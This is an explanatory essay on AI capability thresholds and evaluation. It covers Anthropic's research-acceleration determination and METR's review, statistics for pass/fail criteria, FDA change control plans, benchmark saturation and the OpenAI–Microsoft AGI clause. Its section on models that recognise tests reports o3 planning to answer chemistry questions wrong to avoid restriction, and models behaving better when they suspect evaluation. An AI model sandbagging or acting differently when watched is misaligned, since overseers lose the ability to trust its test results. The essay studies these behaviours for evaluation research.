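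METR is right about the wording, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader told only that the figure was below 2 could not have known how close it was. Still, Anthropic may not have crossed the threshold by July. According to Zinner, METR considered it plausible that it had, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who by November thought the threshold did look crossed, judging from METR's report and the text of the policy.

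Anthropic had good reason to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores measure models that already exist, and the research behind those models is older still. A company that waited until it was certain of the trend would start its safeguards late, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed an acceleration before.

But Anthropic published a conclusion without a forecast that others could check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. The material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment also included forecasts for future models. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the determination was a false alarm or a reasonable precaution against something that had a 60 percent chance of happening.

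The determination also doesn't require a pause, so it has less effect than "threshold" might suggest. Anthropic's policy for this threshold lists ambitious security research, closer testing of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. The company also plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic began some of this work before the threshold was met. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and in October it finished its method for finding jailbreaks, at least for biological weapons safeguards.

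In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only in special cases. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then have to delay development until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence about competitors will be hard to get, so the promise may never take effect. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

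In the second amendment, the company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those would have missed the decision.

### Developers as their own judges

Critics object that the companies write the thresholds, run the tests and can change the rules when a model gets close. Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. The company has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times as its models approached it, and has dropped the rule that safeguards must be ready before it releases a model beyond a threshold.

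*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the first S-1 amendment described another possible change to the policy, meant to keep humans in control of developing frontier models. This change would strengthen the policy, so revisions don't always loosen the company's commitments.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. An outside review by METR, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. A regulator would presumably have asked for a better argument before accepting Anthropic's conclusion, although the review did not show that the risk was high.

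Reviewers depend on the developer's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work, although it made no redactions. Anthropic redacted far more of METR's assessment of AI acceleration. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that these redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

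The chief executive and McCandlish's office make the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has the general power to elect a majority of the board, and a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

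Anthropic replies partly that nobody knows enough yet to write fixed rules. The failure of the sixfold buffer supports this. The company could not follow that rule, so it gave no real protection, and admitting this was better than pretending to comply. Anthropic also publicly records each revision and shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a lot in its August report that it did not have to, some of it rather alarming.

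The argument about competitors is a less convincing reply. It explains why a company might refuse to pause alone, but not why the company should judge for itself whether it has reached a threshold. An outside body could make that judgement without obliging anyone to pause. Anthropic partly agrees, since its policy says that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

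The threshold itself would have remained uncertain even with outside judges. METR's staff had far more access than any regulator has reported having, and they still disagreed about how fast Anthropic was moving. But outside judges would have had less reason to describe an estimate of 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2".

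## How to write a pass or fail criterion

A pass or fail criterion should set out in writing, before the test, the tasks, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the elicitation (the effort made to draw out the model's best performance), the cut-off, how to treat uncertainty in the result, and what follows from each result. Without a rule for uncertainty, for example, evaluators can't tell whether a company with an estimate of 1.97 has crossed a threshold of 2.

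### How an open question changes the verdict

Take the earlier example of a developer that tests a model on 50 practice networks and treats ten or more break-ins as dangerous. If the developer leaves any part of the criterion open, it can choose the verdict after seeing the results:

| Part left open | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The model breaks into 11 networks. The developer decides that two of them were unrealistic and counts 9. |
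| Scoring rule | The model takes full control of 7 networks and reads private files on 5 others. The count is 7 or 12. |
| Attempts | The model has a 10 percent chance at each network. It will break into about 5 with one attempt at each, or about 14 with three. |
| Elicitation | The model breaks into 8 networks with basic tools and 13 with better ones. |
| Cut-off | The model breaks into 11 networks, and the developer argues that 11 is within the margin of error of 9. |
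| Consequences | The model breaks into 12 networks, and the developer orders another test instead of adding safeguards. |

Each of these choices could be reasonable and made in good faith. But if each of the first five parts has two defensible options, there are 32 versions of the test, and some of them will probably give the result the developer wants. A developer can still change its mind after writing the criterion down, but if the document is public and dated, outsiders can see the change.

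### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that the model fails every attempt. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
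|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95 percent confidence level describes how often the method is right. If the true success rate were 5 percent, all 60 attempts would fail only 4.6 percent of the time. If one attempt succeeds, ruling out a success rate of 1 percent takes 473 attempts instead of 299.

The acceptable success rate depends on how often an attacker can try. A model with a success rate of 1 percent has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. A tester who sees 299 failures and no successes therefore can't rule out that an attacker with 299 attempts would very likely succeed. To show that the attacker's chance is below 5 percent, the tester needs about 58 failures and no successes for every attempt the attacker can make. Few developers could run that many trials of tasks that take an agent hours, so they also need other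 evidence, such as the agent's success rate on single steps.

### Why related tasks count for less

The table applies only if the attempts are independent. If all 50 practice networks run the same software with the same flaw, a model that can't exploit the flaw will fail on all of them, and the tester will learn little more from 50 failures than from one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on three benchmarks with groups of related questions. He calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores twice, once as if all the questions were independent and once allowing for similar results within each group. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so dividing that number by the square of the ratio between the two errors gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

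| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio of the errors | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Grouping cost DROP almost nine-tenths of its questions but hardly affected RACE-H, so a tester has to measure the effect and can't assume it.

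A tester cannot estimate this effect from a model that fails every task. Miller's formula measures whether scores in the same group tend to depart from the average together. If every score is zero, the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. The tester could instead estimate the effect from a stronger model that sometimes succeeds. If 299 failed attempts were as closely related as MGSM's questions, they would count for about 85 independent attempts, and a success rate of up to 3.5 percent would be plausible, rather than up to 1 percent.

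Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. In that case, repeating the questions can remove at most two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), so any number of attempts at 50 networks would be no more informative about networks in general than one attempt at each of 150.

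### Showing that a capability is present or absent

A developer might test on the same 50 networks for two different purposes. It might be selling a tool that finds weaknesses in customers' networks, and promise that the tool can break into at least 20 percent of the 50. Or it might consider a 20 percent success rate dangerous and want to show that its model's rate is lower.

A cut-off of ten networks out of 50, though the obvious choice, is wrong for both. A model whose true success rate is exactly 20 percent has a 44 percent chance of breaking into nine or fewer, so a danger test with this cut-off would miss nearly half of such models.

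To show that the capability is present, as the product requires, the developer should require at least 16 break-ins, which keeps the risk of a false claim below 5 percent. The danger threshold requires showing that the capability is absent, so the developer should allow at most 5 break-ins to keep the risk below the same limit.

| Break-ins out of 50 | Product goal | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
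| 0 to 5 | Not met | Developer can treat the capability as absent |
| 6 to 15 | Not shown, so keep working | Not ruled out, so add safeguards |
| 16 to 50 | Met | Present, so add safeguards |

The two tests differ most between 6 and 15, where the evidence is inconclusive. Whoever writes the criterion has to specify who bears the burden of proof in that range. A larger test would narrow the inconclusive range, for example from 12–30 percent to about 17–23 percent with 500 networks.

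The burden of proof should fall on the conclusion that would do more harm if it were wrong. A developer that wrongly concludes its product isn't ready loses some time, but one that wrongly concludes a model isn't dangerous may hurt other people. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 100. Adding safeguards is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. METR followed this logic when it faulted Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately showing that the risk was low.

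Elicitation also matters more when a test is meant to show that a capability is absent. Developers have good reason to get the best out of a model when they want to show off a product, but in a danger test a half-hearted effort makes a reassuring result more likely. The criterion should therefore require a minimum effort, such as a certain amount of fine-tuning and the tools a skilled attacker would use. It should also require evidence that the test can detect the capability, such as a human expert or another model succeeding under the same conditions. Even with these requirements, a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform.

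### Testing more than once

If a test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, running it independently on ten harmless models has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. A developer that tests harmless models every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one within a year.

False alarms waste effort, but repeated testing is more dangerous when a developer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. With the limit of five break-ins, a model with a true rate of 20 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of looking safe in any one test. If the developer runs up to ten tests on fresh networks and stops when the model looks safe, that chance rises to 39 percent.

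The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the planned tests. Ten tests with an error rate of 0.5 percent each have a combined error rate just under 5 percent. But this lowers the limit from five break-ins to two. A harmless model with a true break-in rate of 5 percent would pass 96 percent of the time under the old limit, but only 54 percent of the time under the new one.

A sequential design avoids some of this cost by letting the tester check the results after every attempt, under a stopping rule that already allows for the checking. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a harmless success rate of 5 percent from a dangerous one of 20 percent:

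1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each break-in, multiply the ratio by 4 (0.20/0.05). After each failure, multiply it by 0.84 (0.80/0.95).
3. If the ratio reaches 20, stop and treat the model as dangerous. If it falls to 1/20, stop and treat the model as harmless.

The ratio measures how much more likely the results are under the dangerous rate than under the harmless one. Three break-ins within the first nine attempts would raise it above 20, and 18 failures in a row would lower it below 1/20.

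The rule works because a harmless model's break-ins raise the ratio a lot but are rare enough that the expected ratio stays at 1 after every attempt (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1). Since the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it. The same reasoning limits the chance of clearing a model with a 20 percent success rate. For a harmless model, the test takes around 30 attempts on average, compared with 50 for a fixed test of similar reliability.

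This corrects for repeated looks at one model. A developer that tests a series of models still has to divide the permitted error among them to limit false alarms across the series. It also needs new tasks for each test, because its staff learn from each test what the next one will contain.

### The FDA's change control plans

Makers of medical devices already work with criteria of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes. This works less well for software that its maker can improve with new data. A 2022 law therefore allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without another submission.

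*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) recommends that the maker list the specific changes, describe how it will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. For every change, the plan should state the study design, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker should also keep the test data away from the people developing the software. The current edition dates from August 2025.

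Under the 2024 guidance, if a change misses its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may test again only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like corrupted data. This prevents the maker from simply repeating the test until the change passes, although the maker does the investigating.

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples involves an unplanned capability. A hospital monitoring program sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the program to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. After retraining, the maker finds that the program can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must file a new submission before advertising that ability.

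A real update came from IMVARIA, whose program Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from chest scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, some of whom work for the company, compared the two versions on 300 patients:

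| | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program detects | More than 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Other patients whom the program correctly clears | More than 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan also required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on both measures. This tests for the absence of a serious decline and puts the burden of proof on the maker. The 95 percent interval for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the new version passed.

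The update met its criteria, but they were not demanding. Version 2 detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected only 11.8 percent of cases, a weakness that can't be seen in an overall average. The company also tested version 2 on the same 300 patients it had used to test version 1. None of them were in the training data, but the researchers acknowledge that this was not an independent validation.

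With a margin of 10 points, a device compared only with its previous version could also lose a few points with every update and never fail a test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies a rule of this kind to a program that predicts sepsis. One retrained version detected 70.2 percent of cases, above the fixed minimum of 66 percent. But the original had detected 72.3 percent and the rule allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so the software referred the new version for clinical review.

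Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The public documents covered all four elements the study looked for in only 72 percent of cases, so outsiders often can't check a device against its plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent).

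The guidance is not binding, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that it doesn't set an acceptable level of performance. Each maker proposes its own cut-offs but, unlike the developers of frontier models, has to persuade an outside body to accept them before it runs the test.

A plan must also keep the device within its intended use and can cover only changes the maker foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which discusses a proposal to introduce such plans in the EU, notes that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee these changes. These limits are a much greater obstacle for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use and can gain abilities that nobody listed. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI.

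## Judging maturity against metrics fixed in advance

A pass or fail criterion has to use something the developer can count, such as break-ins on 50 practice networks, even though the developer wants to know whether the model can break into real ones. Success on the practice networks may predict success on real ones when the developer chooses the metric, but stop predicting it later as models and training methods change. The developer could then pass a model that lacks the capability or fail one that has it.

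### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that a benchmark can be used to compare models only while they score in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through the middle quickly.

A model that gets 98 percent of questions right makes four times as many mistakes as one that gets 99.5 percent right. At those rates per step, the first model would complete a 100-step task without error 13 percent of the time, and the second 61 percent. But on a test of 100 questions, the first will typically score about 98 and the second 99 or 100, and a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference. A developer whose milestone is a score of 95 would treat the two as equally mature.

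METR's time horizon tasks have nearly reached this point. Claude Opus 4.6 completes more than 80 percent of them, which helps explain why its horizon estimate is so imprecise. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that different levels of capability are very hard to tell apart in this range.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but this changes the metric. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates for the same models before and after METR enlarged and revised its task set:

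| Model | Horizon on the original 170 tasks | Horizon on the new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

If a developer had set a milestone in 2025 at a three-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have missed it on the old tasks and met it on the new ones. Neither result is a mistake, since the new estimates mostly lie within the old margins of error. But if a milestone specifies a horizon and not the task set, it can be unclear whether a model has met it.

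### Training towards the test

Any task that a program can grade can also be used to train models with reinforcement learning, which may be why Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. To keep an automatic test from overstating what models can do, an evaluator has to make the tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, and developers have far more money to spend than evaluators.

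SWE-bench counts a software problem as solved if the model's change to the code passes a set of automatic tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the human maintainers who decide what goes into a project rejected half of the changes that had passed, mainly for poor code quality and for ignoring the project's conventions. If they rejected the same share of Claude Opus 4.5's passing changes, its score of 80.9 percent would mean acceptable changes for about 40 percent of problems. Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so the gap between the model and a human programmer is smaller than this suggests.

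*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmarks imply time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google saw. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing.

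The exact ratios deserve little weight. The benchmark horizons are estimated from scores on a capability index, not measured directly, and the 80 percent horizon is less reliable than the 50 percent one. Company work also depends on background knowledge that the model may lack, though a human employee would be expected to pick it up. The direction of the gap is better supported. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set, and that people disagree about how to interpret this.

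### Weak elicitation

A poor test can also make a model look less capable than it is. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran several models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR concluded that Vivaria had slightly improved these two models' performance, for reasons it could not identify. The difference nearly disappeared on the enlarged task set, so the effect is small and hard to predict.

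Both set-ups were serious attempts to get good performance. A deliberately simple one lowers the score more, as with the 7-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench. People also keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release, so a conclusion that the model lacks a capability can go out of date even if the developer never changes the model.

### Models that recognise a test

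In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. When one of each kind is compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the test the higher likelihood 83 percent of the time. People do so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

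Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025, o3 found a document saying that a model would not be released if it did too well on a chemistry test. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get at least six of the ten questions wrong. A developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that o3 was weak at chemistry. The researchers built the scenario to tempt the model, so the experiment shows that a model can plan to underperform but doesn't measure how often this happens.

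For milestones that require good behaviour, tests may instead overstate a model's maturity, because the model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, reports that the model voiced such suspicions in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with these suspicions, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

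Fine-tuning is a partial check for hidden capabilities, because it is harder for a model to keep answering badly when training rewards every right answer. But the developer needs a supply of right answers, and it usually doesn't have one for good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure skills that a program cannot score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Time horizons on tasks that a program can score kept growing exponentially.

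Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Scoring philosophical arguments tests whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one when nobody can look up the answer. AI researchers need this skill to choose a research direction. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September, one of the five tasks used a dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions, with experts' ratings of each. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion, such as whether utilitarianism is true, can often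 still agree on whether a particular objection is any good.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes. The three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave nearly full marks to a different critique, according to which the second premise brings in the "ought" by declaring Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs true.

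The main score is roughly the share of pairs of critiques that a model ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on the worst mistakes. GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models tested, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to rating critiques.

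This dataset could also mislead. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. One researcher also supplied nearly two-thirds of the ratings, so a model trained on them might learn that person's taste.

Models' judgement is improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar must be lower than being useful to METR's staff, or the two findings would conflict. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A forecaster can extrapolate much less from a change in verbal grades than from a curve of time horizons.

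### When benchmarks can no longer rule a capability out

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer needs a test that the model fails and that a dangerous model would pass. By early 2026, some evaluators were arguing that such tests were running out. Harder tests are possible but take longer to build. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and, at $300 an hour, cost nearly a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If a test takes six months to build and models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, those horizons will roughly triple before the test is ready. The more pessimistic evaluators expect that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

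Unsolved research problems are an alternative, since nobody can have trained a model on their solutions. But each works only once, because a published solution can enter the training data of later models. A model's failure to solve a famous problem also doesn't show that the model is harmless.

Developers have already turned to other evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's automated tests for AI research that the tests could no longer rule the capability out. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and all 16 said no. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 17 percent of all the company's researchers saying yes. The 16 also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

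Outside experts are more independent but often rely on the developer for information. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member, along with background knowledge of earlier models. METR also ran a few of its own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, a conclusion that a benchmark score alone would not have supported.

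A third approach measures how much faster people work with a model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measure avoids the problem of a maximum score, but the pilot covered only one task, whose result can be measured by timing the program. Larger studies of this kind can take months, and developers may release a newer model before they finish.

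### Goertzel's argument about partial progress

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more basic difficulty years before these tests existed. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014), he asked why it is so hard to measure partial progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He argued that general intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", in which different kinds of memory and reasoning help each other with problems that each gets stuck on alone. A system with one part missing may therefore do far worse than one would expect from a nearly complete design. A narrow program built for a particular test could easily beat it, so anyone who judged by the test would choose the wrong project to support.

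An invented example shows how this could mislead. A research project succeeds only if a model plans, programs and analyzes well and chooses a worthwhile question. Its chances of doing each are independent.

| Stage | Planning, programming and analysis, each | Choice of question | Average of the four | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 5% | 39% | 0.6% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 73% | 4% |
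| Late | 95% | 95% | 95% | 81% |

Between the early and middle stages, the average nearly doubles, but the project is still very unlikely to succeed. The next improvement adds less to the average but makes the project likely to succeed.

Large models contradict the strong form of Goertzel's argument, because they were useful long before they were complete. GPT-3 could do arithmetic and answer questions without tools, images or training in long chains of reasoning, and later models improved as developers added these. The skills also tend to improve together, which is why a single index can predict scores on many benchmarks. Goertzel had in mind systems whose parts researchers would design and then connect, whereas a language model is a single network that learns most of its skills in the same training run.

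A weaker form of the argument still holds. Models can fix isolated problems in code and still fail to produce changes that maintainers accept. They have also made great progress on checkable research tasks, but have not designed an evaluation that METR's staff would use. If judgement is the missing skill, research automation could look slow until judgement improves and then speed up sharply. Tests of the separate skills can show that a model has made progress, but not what fraction of the way to automating research it has come.

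### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a very large amount of money depended on a definition of maturity. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for rights to its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing it. The companies changed the test repeatedly:

| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
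|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | In addition, a test of whether systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement |
| October 2025 | No new published definition | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on AGI | Nobody needs to decide |

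The first definition, from OpenAI's charter, lacks most of what a usable criterion needs. It doesn't specify which work counts, how much "most" is, or whether the AI may cost more than the people it replaces.

*The Information* reported the profit test in December 2024, and *WIRED* later reported that Microsoft would have to agree that OpenAI had met it. The $100 billion threshold was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it depends on prices, competition and the number of customers. A company could make that much profit from an assistant that can't do most jobs, or build a system that can do them all and make no profit because it spends all its revenue on computers.

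The 2025 agreement gave the decision to an outside panel and made less depend on it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the panel had verified AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or state the standard they would apply.

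Under the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, although the licence is no longer exclusive. Fixed dates are a sensible solution for two companies dividing revenue, because both can easily tell when a date has passed. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can't rely on dates, because the danger depends on what the model can do.

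### Fixing the procedure and the judges

Despite these failures, one reason to keep fixed metrics is that they are harder to bias than expert judgements made after seeing the model. A developer can choose agreeable experts, show them favourable evidence or keep asking until it hears what it wants. Honest experts can also disagree, and when the evidence is ambiguous, a judge who wants a particular answer can find support for it. In its study of Anthropic's acceleration, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

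A fixed test is also easy to repeat, and anyone can compare its scores across models and years. Even an imperfect test can serve as a trigger. If a model passes the practice-network test for the first time, the developer has good reason to examine it more closely, whether or not the test can show what the model would do to a real network.

For the final decision, a developer can choose the procedure and the judges in advance without setting a target score. Suppose the milestone is that a model can design useful evaluations. Before training ends, the developer names five outside experts. It later gives them 20 designs, ten from the model and ten from experienced researchers, without revealing which are which. The model meets the milestone if the experts would use at least as many of the model's designs as of the researchers'. The developer publishes every vote, and may not replace a judge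 or repeat the exercise with the same model. This test needs no answer key, and it doesn't saturate until models are better than people.

Cooper and colleagues used some of the same safeguards. Raters were not shown who had written a critique, and when they changed a rating after discussion, the dataset kept the original rating. Hiding the source worked only partly, because it was often obvious that a model had written a critique.

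A panel is also less reliable than might be expected from its size. If each of five judges is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. But if all five rely on the same incomplete file from the developer, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the majority may do no better than one judge. The procedure therefore has to guarantee the judges both independence and access to evidence. It also has to specify what happens if they can't agree. If they can't agree about a dangerous capability, the developer should add the safeguards.

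## Fixed schedules and their risks

Developers who have chosen the judges and the procedure in advance still have to decide when the judging should happen. Some announce a date by which a capability should exist, as OpenAI did with its automated research intern, and this deadline can change what researchers work on. Others test their systems at regular intervals, for example every six months, and the length of the interval determines how far a system can advance before anyone checks it.

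### OpenAI's automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, set goals of building an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling both dates "plausible", and he wrote on X that the company might totally fail.

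On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it had reached the first goal. The description of the intern had changed along the way:

| Date | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system with "research intern" capabilities that would significantly accelerate human research, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors |
| March 2026 | A system to which one can delegate tasks that would take a person a few days |
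| September 2026 | A system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for several days |

The Decoder reported the promise of acceleration in *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. It reported the March version, which comes from an interview with Pachocki, in *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The September version is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

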